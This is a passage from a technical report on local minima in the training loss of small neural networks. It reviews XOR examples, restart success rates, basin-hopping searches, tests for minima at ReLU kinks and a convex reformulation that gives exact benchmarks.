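This argument works for cross-entropy as well as squared loss, as long as the best linear fit has finite weights. On XOR the best linear fit outputs 0 everywhere, so this trap has the same loss as two dead units, 0.693. A better example is the "flattened XOR" dataset of Świrszcz and colleagues, which has (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.6) with label 1, and (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.2) with label 0. Its best linear fit under cross-entropy is about 1.13(x₁ − x₂), which misclassifies two of the four points and has a loss of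 0.612. A two-unit ReLU network with output bias −2.26 can compute this fit. Unit 1 has input weights (1, −1), bias 2 and output weight 1.13, and unit 2 has input weights (0, 0), bias 1 and output weight 0. Both units are active on all four points, so the network is at a local minimum, even though two ReLU units can classify the dataset correctly.

Świrszcz and colleagues trained networks on this dataset and found that the ones that failed were indeed almost linear near the data points. They suggest that most of the points had ended up in a single linear region of the network.

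How common are datasets with such a minimum? Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks*, show that under squared loss almost any dataset will do. They assume:

- a network with one output and at least two hidden units;
- ReLU, leaky ReLU or a similar activation made of two straight pieces;
- distinct data points whose targets no linear function fits exactly.

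The proof starts from the least-squares linear fit. One hidden unit computes this fit plus a constant large enough to keep its input positive on every point, and the output bias subtracts the constant. The other units are also active on every point but have output weight zero. Any small change to the parameters adds a linear function to the output, and the errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with every linear function, so the loss can't fall. The second half of the proof gives a network with lower loss, in which different units are active on different points.

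The theorem applies to arbitrarily wide networks. Even with more hidden units than data points, there is still a region of weights where every unit is active on every point, and all local minima in that region are spurious. Rescaling a unit gives infinitely many more such minima.

He, Wang and Tao (2020), in *Piecewise Linear Activations Substantially Shape the Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks*, extend the result to any depth, to several outputs and to a wide class of losses that includes cross-entropy. They require distinct data points that a linear model cannot fit, and hidden layers wider than the output layer. The activation can be any piecewise linear function with a kink where the slopes on the two sides don't add to zero, which rules out the absolute value but not ReLU. For classification, they describe the condition on the data as linear inseparability. This condition matters under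 cross-entropy because the loss of a linear model on separable data tends to zero as its weights grow, so the network would not get stuck at a linear fit.

He et al. divide weight space into cells, one for each combination of activation patterns. They prove that in a two-layer network with a convex loss, all the local minima inside one cell have the same loss, and a path of constant loss connects them. This is because f is linear in the products vⱼwⱼ and vⱼbⱼ within a cell, so the loss is a convex function of those products. Two runs that end at minima inside the same cell therefore reach the same loss, even if their weights are very different. On the XOR points, a ReLU unit can have 14 different activation patterns, so two units have 105 combinations, ignoring order, and minima inside the cells can have at most 105 different losses.

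Often only some of the units are active on all the data. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) treats dead units and always-active units as two versions of the same fault, in which the line where the unit switches on lies outside the data. An always-active unit receives a gradient proportional to its output weight and to the errors that a linear function could correct. If the other units have already corrected those errors, the gradient is zero and the line stays outside the data. The unit can also be stuck because its output weight has the wrong sign to reduce the remaining errors.

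### Bad minima without ReLU

Smooth units can get stuck too, although they never die and are never exactly linear on the data. Researchers long disagreed about this even for XOR. Bosman and colleagues recount that one paper claimed XOR has no local minima, and another reported a year later that it has stationary points but that these are saddles. In their own experiments on several classification problems, squared loss had more stationary points than cross-entropy.

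Świrszcz and colleagues used a dataset of ten points in the plane to show that a sigmoid network can have a poor local minimum. Their network has two sigmoid hidden units and uses cross-entropy loss. At one set of weights, the gradient is zero to numerical precision and all nine eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives are positive, so the point is a local minimum. The average loss there is 0.578, and the network classifies only four of the ten points correctly. Other weights give a loss of 0.382 and classify eight points correctly. This report is about ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy, so the example matches only in its loss. Their five-point example has ReLU units but uses squared loss.

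The sigmoid example was hard to find. Świrszcz and colleagues had to fix the weights and run gradient descent on the positions of the data points until the gradient with respect to the weights vanished. They conjecture that no dataset with fewer than ten points would give such an example for this network.

*Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, 1995) proves that, with squared loss, the number of local minima for a single neuron with a logistic (sigmoid) output can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. With cross-entropy, the same neuron is ordinary logistic regression, whose loss is convex, so every local minimum is global. The number of minima under squared loss may therefore be a poor guide to the number under cross-entropy.

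### Does training run into these minima?

The theorems prove that bad minima exist, often infinitely many, but they don't establish how much of weight space leads to them. Liu (2020), in *Understanding Global Loss Landscape of One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks Part 2*, argues that very little of it does for real data. Given an activation pattern, one can calculate the weights that would minimise the squared loss if the pattern never changed. These weights are a true local minimum only if they produce that pattern, which means that no data point may lie between a unit's current switching line and the line it would have at the minimum. This becomes less likely as the number of data points grows.

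Liu tested this on 200 images from MNIST (handwritten 0s and 1s) and 200 from CIFAR-10 (aeroplanes and cars), using ten hidden units, squared loss and random weights with a range of biases. Liu found no local minimum inside any sampled cell unless all the units were dead. Gradient descent also always left its starting cell unless all the units were dead.

This is evidence against one kind of trap, but it does not rule out several others. Liu did not test whether runs that leave their first cell go on to reach the lowest loss. The test also covers only minima where the loss is differentiable. In the 0.477 case on XOR, the live unit can drift to the edge of its cell, where its input is zero on (0,0) or (1,1), and a search inside cells would miss that. Laurent and von Brecht prove that under the hinge loss all local minima lie on such edges, except those in or bordering perfectly flat regions.

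The loss on the image data probably doesn't have the minimum constructed by Yun and colleagues, which exists only when no linear model fits the labels exactly. Each image has 784 or 1,024 pixels, so a linear model has many more weights than there are images and can probably fit the labels exactly. Liu also ran the test on two overlapping Gaussian clouds in three dimensions, where no linear fit is exact. With large positive biases, all the units were active on all the points, and the test again found no minimum. But the best linear fit gives a local minimum in that cell, which the test seems to have missed. (Liu's network has no output bias, but two always-active units with output weights of opposite sign can replace it.)

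Failure is common, at least on XOR with two ReLU units. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained 1,000 such networks for ten million steps each, using cross-entropy, the Adam optimiser and inputs of ±1 instead of 0 and 1. Only 296 reached a loss below 10⁻¹². Świrszcz and colleagues had similarly low success rates in their own restarts.

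## How often do restarts on one dataset end at different losses?

On XOR, about seven in ten restarts of a network with two ReLU units fail to reach the lowest loss, compared with about one in ten, or fewer, with seven units. Restarts on larger datasets have also ended at clearly different losses, but it is harder to tell whether those runs had reached minima or stopped before reaching them.

### Success rates on four data points

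Świrszcz and colleagues trained networks with two to seven hidden units on XOR and on flattened XOR, the four-point dataset from the previous section. The networks had either ReLU or sigmoid units, and were trained with either gradient descent on the full dataset or Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Each cell gives the percentage of random starts that ended with zero training error, first for gradient descent and then for Adam.

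| Hidden units | ReLU, XOR | ReLU, flattened XOR | Sigmoid, XOR | Sigmoid, flattened XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 / 28 | 16 / 7 | 90 / 79 | 62 / 0 |
| 3 | 47 / 52 | 33 / 34 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 0 |
| 4 | 70 / 68 | 66 / 50 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 2 |
| 5 | 80 / 81 | 68 / 51 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 27 |
| 6 | 89 / 91 | 69 / 61 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 17 |
| 7 | 89 / 97 | 86 / 69 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 58 |

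If a share q of runs succeeds, the chance that exactly one of two independent restarts succeeds is 2q(1 − q). For ReLU networks trained on XOR by gradient descent, the success rates above give 35% with two units, 50% with three and 20% with seven. This chance peaks at three units because with two, both runs usually fail. The chance that two restarts end at different losses is somewhat higher, since two failed runs can stop at different losses, such as 0.347 and 0.477.

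Sigmoid units did much better than ReLU units on XOR, which fits the dead-unit explanation, since a sigmoid unit always has some slope. But sigmoid networks trained with Adam on flattened XOR failed almost every time with up to four units, while those trained with gradient descent nearly always succeeded with three or more. The gap is too large to be chance, but it could come from the training settings, for example if Adam's runs were too short or its steps too large.

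Świrszcz and colleagues don't report the number of runs behind each percentage, the learning rate, the scale of the starting weights or the loss used for the table. If each cell represents 100 runs, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The difference between 23% and 28% for two ReLU units on XOR and the dip from 27% to 17% in the last column could then easily be due to chance, but the rise with width is much too large and regular for that.

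In the two-unit runs of Theiss and colleagues described above, 29.6% reached the lowest loss, with a sampling error of about three percentage points either way. Świrszcz and colleagues found nearly the same success rate, 28%, with the same optimiser. Theiss and colleagues' runs were so long that a little more time probably wouldn't have helped the failed ones. The successful networks fell into six types, which belong to two families that compute different functions.

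Networks with the minimum number of units can also fail to reach the optimum on an easier target. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) trains ReLU networks to represent a linear function, using the expected loss over infinitely many data points. Two units are enough to represent the function, but gradient descent did not consistently reach the optimum with two units, while it typically did with four.

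### A hundred restarts on a thousand points

XOR has only four data points, and a network with seven units has more than seven times as many weights as data points. Among studies of larger datasets, *A study of local optima for learning feature interactions using neural networks* (Guo and Barbu, 2020) comes closest to this report's question. Guo and Barbu trained two-layer ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss and Adam, and kept the data fixed so that only the training runs differed.

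Guo and Barbu's task was a generalised XOR. Each input is a list of numbers between −1 and 1, and the label is 1 if the product of the first k numbers is positive. No smaller group of these numbers carries any information about the label, so the network has to combine all k. They used 1,000 data points and 100 random starts for each of k = 3, 4 and 5, with 64 hidden units for k = 3 and 128 for k = 4 and 5. They had chosen these widths after a trial with ten starts per width, because the best run at these widths fitted the training data well and did best on new data.

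When they sorted the 100 final losses, there was a large gap between the lowest and the highest for every k. The runs also differed in training AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher output to a randomly chosen point with label 1 than to one with label 0. (An AUC of 1 means a perfect ordering, and ½ is what random guessing achieves.)

Guo and Barbu take the different losses as evidence of many local minima with different values. They do not describe any test of the gradient at the end of training, though, and there are other ways to get different losses from equally long runs:

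- A run may be waiting at a saddle, as the 50-unit network of Wu and colleagues did twice.
- A run that already classifies every point correctly may still be on the long, slow descent towards zero.
- If the optimiser uses mini-batches and a fixed learning rate, the weights may keep moving around a low region without settling.

The AUC values are evidence against the second explanation. A run that classifies every point correctly has a training AUC of exactly 1, so the runs with lower values misclassified some points. These runs may have stopped at bad minima, or at saddles they would eventually have left. Determining which would require continuing the runs or examining the slope and curvature of the loss where they stopped.

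The experiment also can't show whether the best of the 100 runs found the lowest possible loss. That requires a dataset with a known optimum, like the one for which *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) measures the remaining gap to the optimum. But on these datasets a single run could end with a much higher loss than another run of the same length, so for someone with a fixed training budget it was worth trying several.

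Guo and Barbu then ran 200 starts on each of five real classification datasets, ranging in size from 1,728 car evaluations to the 7,797 recordings of spoken letters in ISOLET. The final losses differed there too, although Guo and Barbu describe XOR as the extreme case. They chose these datasets to test a method for escaping bad optima by training a large network and gradually removing units and inputs. They wanted fewer than 10,000 points, because they expected training on large datasets to be easy, and they avoided data on which networks rarely train successfully. The results on these five datasets are therefore weak evidence of how often restarts differ on real data.

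The pruning method reached lower losses than ordinary training on four of the five. This suggests that 200 restarts can all miss a lower loss, but the pruned networks had different connections from the ones they were compared with, so the two methods did not search the same set of weights.

### How many restarts until one succeeds?

Guo and Barbu also measured what they call the hit time, the average number of random starts needed to find a run with a training AUC of at least 0.95. If a share q of starts succeeds, the expected number is 1/q. The success rates of Świrszcz and colleagues for ReLU on XOR under gradient descent therefore correspond to about 4.3 starts with two units and 1.1 with seven. A 95% chance of at least one success would require 12 starts with two units and 2 with seven.

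In the hit-time experiment, Guo and Barbu used 20 hidden units and 3,000 data points, and added inputs that have no effect on the label. The hit time grew faster than exponentially with the total number of inputs. They conclude that learning 3-, 4- or 5-way XOR this way becomes impractical with hundreds of irrelevant inputs.

A probable reason is that the starting weights point in random directions. With more inputs, a smaller fraction of each unit's weight falls on the k relevant ones, and the part of its gradient that comes from their interaction is weaker. The random part of the gradient, which comes from having only 3,000 points, doesn't shrink in the same way, so most units begin by fitting accidental patterns in the irrelevant inputs.

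The growth can't continue forever. With 2,999 inputs, a linear function can fit any labels on 3,000 points in general position, so a network could reach a training AUC of 1 by memorising the data. With fewer inputs, the network can still memorise part of the data with its hidden units. The amount of data had a similar effect when Guo and Barbu kept p at 15 and varied n. For some widths, the average loss over ten starts was especially high around n = 1,000 for 4-way XOR and n = 3,000 for 5-way XOR. The network can memorise the labels when there is much less data, and the true pattern stands out when there is much more.

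The rising hit time shows that a smaller share of starts succeed. It doesn't show that the number of shallow local minima increases rapidly, which is how Guo and Barbu describe it. When the hit time is 1,000, one start in 1,000 succeeds. The other 999 could all end at the same bad minimum or at 999 different ones, and some might not be at a minimum at all. A training AUC of 0.95 is also a fairly loose threshold. AUC depends only on the order of the outputs, so two runs that pass the threshold can have quite different losses.

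### Searching for every minimum

Restarts tend to find minima that attract many starts and miss those that attract few. To list the minima themselves, one needs a different kind of search. Mehta and colleagues adapted one from chemistry, where researchers use it to find the stable arrangements of a molecule. Their method, basin-hopping, works as follows:

1. Minimise the loss from some starting weights.
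2. Change the resulting weights at random and minimise again.
3. Move to the new minimum if its loss is lower, and sometimes even if it is higher.
4. Repeat from there.

They then searched between pairs of minima for connecting saddles, and this often revealed further minima. They applied this search to the tanh networks and penalised cross-entropy loss introduced earlier, with one to six hidden units and penalties from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹. These networks have so few weights that the search was nearly exhaustive.

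The number of minima grew rapidly with the number of hidden units and fell as the penalty became stronger. With six units and a penalty of 10⁻², only two minima remained besides the one with all weights at zero. At one of those two, three of the six units had no connections left. A stronger penalty removes minima because it adds the same upward curvature in every direction, so shallow dips in the loss merge with neighbouring saddles and disappear.

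Wider networks had more minima, but the losses of those minima were much closer together, so which one a run found hardly affected its loss. At the weakest penalty, a network with one or two units had minima that failed to fit XOR. With three or more units, all but the trivial minimum fit the data, and the losses were so close that Mehta and colleagues had to enlarge the scale of their plot 5,000-fold to separate them.

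The best two-unit solution was no longer a minimum in these wider networks. If we add units with all their weights at zero, it becomes a saddle with h − 2 downhill directions, one for each added unit. A run that reaches it can therefore lower the loss further by giving the added units nonzero weights.

Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Perspective*, used similar methods on larger datasets. In one task, the network received the three distances between three atoms and had to predict which of four stable arrangements the atoms would settle into. The loss was again cross-entropy with weight decay, and the hidden units used tanh.

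| Hidden units | Minima found | Connecting saddles found |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 162 | 1,504 |
| 4 | 2,559 | 10,112 |
| 5 | 4,752 | 18,779 |
| 6 | 19,045 | 34,052 |

The number of minima grew more than a hundredfold between three and six units, and in this task not all of them were equally good. Those with low training loss behaved much like the best one on new data. When a network at a minimum with higher loss was compared with the best network, one was right and the other wrong on 20% to 40% of the test cases.

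Ballard and colleagues also trained a network with ten hidden units on 1,000 MNIST digits. It had about 8,000 weights, far too many for an exhaustive search. They found 142 minima, all within a narrow range of training loss. Error rates on 10,000 new images ranged from 13.3% to 16.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points. Many pairs of minima got different images wrong, so networks with similar losses and error rates had not necessarily learned the same thing.

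The same researchers also fitted the product of two sine waves and a decaying exponential, with only five parameters, to 100 noisy points. This problem had 89 minima. The best one fitted the data closely, and the squared error at each of the other 88 was roughly ten times as high or more. The curve-fitting problem had fewer minima than the digit network, but choosing among them at random would be far worse.

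Basin-hopping is more likely to move to a minimum if its loss is low, so these searches may miss many high minima on a large network. That could make the range of losses on MNIST look narrower than it is. The searches also don't measure how often an ordinary training run from random weights would reach each minimum.

### Random walks down the slope

In *Visualising Basins of Attraction*, Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig (2019) looked for loss values at which a downhill walk slows or stops. At each step, they moved every weight in its downhill direction by a random amount up to a fixed limit. The randomness keeps the walk from settling completely. They recorded the loss and the gradient's size along the way, and used the second derivatives to tell minima from saddles.

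They applied this to seven classification datasets, using one hidden layer of sigmoid units, and compared cross-entropy with squared loss. For each setting they ran ten walks per weight, so 90 for XOR and 79,600 for MNIST. The walks started from weights between −1 and 1 or between −10 and 10. The wider range revealed the larger differences between the two losses:

| Dataset | Hidden units | Weights | Levels under squared loss | Levels under cross-entropy |
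|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 2 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Iris flowers | 4 | 35 | several | 1 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 81 | 3 | 1 |
| Glass | 9 | 150 | several | 1 |
| Cancer | 10 | 321 | 3 | 1 |
| Heart disease | 10 | 341 | 3 | 1 |

When walks started from the narrower range, both loss functions had four levels on XOR. Most of the walks that began at a high loss first slowed at the worst level and then went on to one of the three better ones. They rarely moved between those three. On the other datasets, almost every cross-entropy walk slowed in only one low region, near a loss of zero.

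The difference arises partly because the two losses have different slopes. When a sigmoid output is confidently wrong, squared loss is almost flat, because the output barely responds to a change in the weights. Cross-entropy keeps a strong slope in that case, since its derivative with respect to f is p − y. Squared loss can therefore have flat regions at high loss where cross-entropy has none.

Walks can end at different losses even when such a plot has only one level. On the glass dataset, cross-entropy walks with small starting weights and small steps ended with an average training accuracy of 93.8% (standard deviation 1.6 points). With large starting weights and large steps, the average was 69.6% (standard deviation 7.8 points). The large random steps probably account for much of that spread. If a walk can't settle, its final loss doesn't show how low a normal training run would have gone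 from the same start.

Bosman and colleagues conclude that local minima become rarer as the number of weights grows. In the table, though, the dataset changes along with the number of weights, so either could be responsible. In their other study of the same year, on network architecture, they kept the XOR data fixed and changed only the width. They found three levels of local minima with two ELU units, two levels with four units, and none with twenty.

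The last figure is less certain than it looks. Two levels remained with twenty units, but Bosman and colleagues counted neither as a local minimum because the loss did not curve upwards in every direction. In a network with many spare units, some weights have no effect on the output, so even a true minimum is flat in some directions and would fail this test.

### Number, spread and share of starts

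Mehta and colleagues found more minima on XOR as they added hidden units, while Bosman and colleagues found fewer. Both used cross-entropy on the same four points. The results differ mainly because Bosman and colleagues counted levels of the loss visible in a plot, not individual minima. Minima whose losses differ by a tiny amount appear as one level, so nearly all of the many minima that Mehta and colleagues found with three or more units would fall on a single level.

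Weight decay also creates differences in loss that would not otherwise exist. Two ReLU units can fit XOR by giving a separate unit to each point with label 1, as network C does, or to each point with label 0. Without weight decay, the loss of both solutions tends to zero as their weights grow, so they would appear at the same level in a plot of the loss. With the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² and λ = 0.001, they become two separate minima. The total loss is 0.046 at the first and 0.051 at the second, which needs larger weights to reach the same margins. Mehta and colleagues used weight decay, but Bosman and colleagues do not describe using it.

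Neither kind of count gives the probability that two restarts will disagree. Suppose the possible final losses are L₁, L₂, and so on, and a share qₖ of random starts ends at Lₖ. Two independent restarts then end at different losses with probability

1 − Σₖ qₖ².

If half the starts end at one loss and half at another, two random restarts end at different losses half the time. That falls to at most 2% of the time if 99% of starts end at one loss, even if the other 1% are spread over thousands of other minima. The number of possible losses, K, only sets an upper limit of 1 − 1/K on this probability, reached when all K losses are equally common.

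Sigmoid networks on XOR can have bad local minima that few random starts reach. Bosman and colleagues found several levels of local minima under both losses for networks with two hidden units. In the experiment by Świrszcz and colleagues, gradient descent succeeded in 90% of runs at the same size, so at most a tenth of the starts ended in bad minima. Two-unit ReLU networks also have bad minima on the same four points, but about three quarters of their starts failed.

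Mehta and colleagues suggest that random starts are unlikely to find the global minimum reliably unless there are few minima. That is plausible for their wider networks if "reliably" means finding the single lowest point. But how much the final losses vary depends much more on how far apart the minima are in loss than on how many there are. When all the minima are within a tiny fraction of the best loss, restarts reach almost the same loss, and whether we count the results as different depends on the tolerance we choose.

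The differences are sometimes larger. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) reports teacher–student experiments with ReLU units in which the final losses cluster around distinct levels, each matching a family of minima. On XOR, failed runs of a two-unit ReLU network can end at a loss of 0.347 or higher, while successful runs approach zero. No reasonable tolerance would count these outcomes as the same loss, and failures are common enough at that width that a single run is a poor guide to how low a loss the network can reach.

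## How can one check that a run has found the best minimum?

With unpenalised cross-entropy, a run that classifies every training point correctly needs no further check, because scaling up its outputs brings the loss as close to zero as we like. Checking is harder when a run still misclassifies some points, or when it uses weight decay, which makes the lowest loss an unknown positive number. In these cases we need to check first that the run has reached a minimum, and then that no other weights give a lower loss.

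### Minimum or unfinished training?

The usual check is whether the gradient has become very short, but it isn't obvious how short it needs to be. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, tried different thresholds on a linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and has no nonlinear activation. They could check the results because a formula gives all of this network's stationary points. Points with a squared gradient length below 10⁻¹⁰ showed the correct relationship between loss and curvature, but points picked as soon as the squared length fell below 10⁻² showed a badly wrong one.

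A gradient can also be small with no stationary point nearby. Frye and colleagues illustrate this with a function whose slope in x is x³ − 6x + 9. The slope has a local minimum of about 3.34 at x = √2 but reaches zero only at x = −3. A method that looks for stationary points by reducing the slope can therefore get stuck at √2. They call such a point gradient-flat. The Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) times the gradient is zero there, so a small step along the gradient leaves the gradient almost unchanged.

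To see how common this is, they ran 100 searches for stationary points on a small nonlinear autoencoder with two hidden layers, trained on 10,000 shrunken MNIST images. In 14% of the searches, the squared gradient length fell below 10⁻¹⁰. Another 28% ended in gradient-flat regions, and the rest did neither. One search stopped at an almost exactly gradient-flat point where the squared gradient length was 2 × 10⁻⁵, smaller than any they saw during ordinary training on the same loss. A cross-entropy classifier gave similar results.

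These searches minimised the gradient rather than the loss, so the percentages don't apply to training runs. Gradient descent doesn't stop at a gradient-flat point, because the gradient there isn't zero, but it can slow down so much that the loss curve looks flat long before the run is finished.

### Kinks

At a ReLU kink, the gradient test can fail in the opposite way, with the gradient staying large even though the run is at a minimum. The simplest case is |x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at its minimum, x = 0. *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* (Tian and So, 2023) points out that a descent method on |x| will almost surely never reach a point with a small slope, however close it gets to x = 0.

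Trained networks often end up at kinks. In *Efficiently testing local optimality and escaping saddles for ReLU networks*, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) did 280 runs on random Gaussian data with squared loss, using one or ten hidden units. After 200,000 steps of Adam with a shrinking step size, they counted the data points that gave a unit an input within 10⁻⁵ of zero. With one unit, ten inputs and 10,000 data points, the average was 9.3, and the maximum possible for a unit on such data is ten. With ten units and 1,000 inputs, the average was 1,058 for the whole network. They chose settings where the final loss was well above zero, so networks that fit their data may behave differently.

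If M of these zero inputs occur at once, up to 2^M smooth pieces of the loss meet at that point. Yun and colleagues found a way to avoid testing each piece:

1. For each unit, check whether some weighted average of the gradients on the surrounding pieces is zero.
2. Check that the loss doesn't fall along the edges where the pieces meet. There are only 2M of these, and every other direction is a combination of them.
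3. Along directions in which the loss is flat to first order, check that it doesn't curve downwards.

If any check fails, the test returns a direction in which the loss falls, and training can continue from there. The test works for any convex, twice-differentiable loss, including cross-entropy. But the weights must be exactly at the kink, and a training run only gets them close to it.

Tian and So handle this by rounding. Their algorithm works out which unit inputs would be zero at the nearby stationary point, moves to a point where they are exactly zero, and tests that point. The answer is correct if the run is close enough to a stationary point and a further condition holds. They also prove that a similar test for general piecewise linear functions is co-NP-hard, so no method can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

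### Curvature, noise and symmetry

Where the loss has no kinks, the eigenvalues of its Hessian measure how it curves in different directions. At a stationary point, a negative eigenvalue means that the loss can still fall, and if all the eigenvalues are positive, the point is a local minimum. If none are negative but some are zero, the test is inconclusive. Without weight decay, every smooth stationary point of a ReLU network has at least one zero eigenvalue, as Yun and colleagues prove from the rescaling symmetry.

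A network with one unit, one data point at x = 1 and a target of 1 shows why. Without biases, and while the unit is active, its squared loss is (vw − 1)². At v = w = 1, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 4 and 0, with the zero along the curve vw = 1, where the loss is constant. Adding the penalty (λ/2)(v² + w²) moves the minimum to v = w = √(1 − λ/2) and changes the eigenvalues to 4 − 2λ and 2λ. Weight decay makes the test usable, but with a small λ we need enough numerical precision to tell 2λ from zero.

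Dead units add more zero eigenvalues. For the XOR network with two dead units, eight of the nine eigenvalues are zero, even though the point is a local minimum.

A test that takes less computation is to add a little random noise to the final weights and continue training. A run at a saddle should eventually reach a lower loss, while a run at a minimum should return to its old loss. The continuation has to be long, however. If the most negative eigenvalue is −μ, gradient flow multiplies a small displacement along its eigenvector by e^(μt). With μ = 10⁻⁴, a displacement of 0.001 takes about 6.9 million steps to grow to 1 at a learning rate of 0.01. Small noise also won't revive a unit whose inputs are all well below zero, so a run stuck with dead units returns to its old loss.

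To find out whether two finished runs reached the same minimum, we can compare their weights, but only after removing the symmetries:

1. Delete units that are dead or have output weight zero.
2. Rescale each remaining unit so that its input weights and bias together have length 1, and adjust the output weight to compensate.
3. Merge units whose input weights and biases now coincide by adding their output weights.
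4. Pair each unit of one network with the closest unit of the other.

Deleting a dead unit can change the network's function away from the training data, so this comparison covers only the fit to that data. It can also fail to match two networks that compute the same function but differ by Ramakrishnan's sign flips. Comparing the networks' outputs on many inputs would detect such pairs.

### What restarts can show

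All these tests examine one place in weight space or compare two. Restarts sample more widely. If two runs converge to different losses, the run with the higher loss has not found the global minimum, but even if all the runs reach the same loss, they may all have missed it.

Suppose a share p of random starts leads to the best minimum. The probability that N independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)^N:

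| Share of starts p | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 3% | 74% | 4.8% | practically 0 |
| 0.3% | 97% | 74% | 5.0% |
| 0.03% | 99.7% | 97% | 74% |

So 100 runs would miss a basin that 0.3% of starts lead to about three times in four. If an outcome never appears in N runs, solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 for p gives a 95% upper bound on its share of starts. For large N this bound is close to 3/N, or 3% after 100 runs and 0.3% after 1,000.

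This bound limits how often the unseen outcome occurs, but not how much lower its loss might be. It also holds only for the training procedure that produced the runs. Someone who used only Adam for the restarts on flattened XOR, with the settings of Świrszcz and colleagues, could have concluded that three sigmoid units weren't enough, although gradient descent succeeded every time.

The best of N runs gives an upper bound on the lowest possible loss. To prove that a run is optimal, we also need a lower bound.

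### An exact benchmark

Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, found a convex problem whose lowest value equals the lowest penalised loss of a two-layer ReLU network with weight decay, provided the network is wide enough. Every local minimum of a convex problem is a global minimum, so a standard solver can find the lowest value from any start.

Their network has no output bias. The hidden biases again act as weights on an extra input fixed at 1, so wⱼ now contains bⱼ. Let X be the matrix whose rows are these extended data points. The aim is to minimise

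ℓ(f) + (λ/2) Σⱼ (‖wⱼ‖² + vⱼ²),

where ℓ(f) is the loss as a function of the network's n outputs on the data. The construction goes as follows.

1. **List the activation patterns.** Write down every set of data points on which a single unit can be active. Number these patterns from 1 to P, and turn pattern k into a diagonal matrix Dₖ with a 1 for each active point and a 0 for each inactive one.
2. **Fix the pattern.** For a unit with pattern k, the ReLU does nothing except multiply by Dₖ, so the unit's outputs on the data are DₖXw, which is linear in w.
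3. **Keep the weights consistent with the pattern.** The unit's input must be at least zero on active points and at most zero on the others, or (2Dₖ − I)Xw ≥ 0, where I is the identity matrix. The weights that satisfy this form a cone, because multiplying w by a positive number doesn't break any of the inequalities.
4. **Merge the two layers.** A unit's contribution depends only on the product of v and w. For a unit with a positive output weight, define s = vw, so that it adds DₖXs to the outputs. For one with a negative output weight, define t = |v|w, so that it subtracts DₖXt.
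5. **Rewrite the penalty.** As before, the penalty on a unit is smallest when ‖w‖ = |v|. It then equals λ times the length of the merged vector, ‖s‖ or ‖t‖.

The resulting problem has one vector sₖ and one vector tₖ for each pattern:

minimise ℓ( Σₖ DₖX(sₖ − tₖ) ) + λ Σₖ (‖sₖ‖ + ‖tₖ‖)

subject to (2Dₖ − I)Xsₖ ≥ 0 and (2Dₖ − I)Xtₖ ≥ 0 for every k.

The problem is convex because the outputs are linear in the unknowns, the loss is convex in the outputs, and lengths and cones are convex. Pilanci and Ergen derive it for squared loss and extend it to any convex loss, including cross-entropy.

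Each pattern needs at most one vector of each sign. If two units share a pattern and the sign of their output weight, we can replace their merged vectors with the sum, which stays in the cone and gives the same outputs. The length of the sum is at most the total of the two lengths, so every network corresponds to a feasible point of the convex problem with at most the same penalised loss. To convert a feasible point back into a network, we turn each nonzero sₖ into a unit with input weights sₖ/√‖sₖ‖ and output weight √‖sₖ‖, and each nonzero tₖ into a unit with input weights tₖ/√‖tₖ‖ and output weight −√‖tₖ‖.

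The network must have at least as many units as the solution has nonzero vectors. Pilanci and Ergen show that some solution has at most n + 1 of them, so n + 1 units are always enough, and fewer often are. The lowest value of the convex problem is still a lower bound for narrower networks, but they may not be able to reach it.

The number of patterns satisfies

P ≤ 2 Σ C(n − 1, k), summing over k from 0 to r − 1,

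where C(n − 1, k) is a binomial coefficient and r is the rank of X, at most the number of inputs plus one. For XOR, n = 4 and r = 3, which gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14, the same number of patterns as before. These are the patterns of a single unit, so P doesn't depend on the width. A search over the combined patterns of all the units would grow exponentially with h.

### Three points on a line

In *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks*, Ergen and Pilanci (2023) write out the problem for three points in the plane. An even simpler case with one input can be solved by hand. It uses x = −1, 0 and 1 with labels 1, 0 and 1, cross-entropy loss and λ = 0.01.

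A unit switches on at one place along the line and stays on in one direction, so it can be active on no points, on all three, on −1 alone, on −1 and 0, on 0 and 1, or on 1 alone. It cannot be active on 0 alone, or on −1 and 1 without 0. This leaves six patterns, which matches the formula for n = 3 and r = 2.

The solution has three nonzero vectors, which give this network:

| Unit | Input weight | Bias | Output weight |
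|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 0 | 2.41 |
| 2 | −2.41 | 0 | 2.41 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.52 | −1.52 |

It computes f(x) = 5.79|x| − 2.31 on all three points and gives the correct label a probability of 97% at −1 and 1 and 91% at 0. The cross-entropy is 0.052 and the penalty is 0.139, for a total of 0.191.

We can confirm that this is the global minimum by asking whether an extra unit would help. Give the new unit input weights and a bias with combined length 1, and calculate

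g(w, b) = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) max(0, wxᵢ + b),

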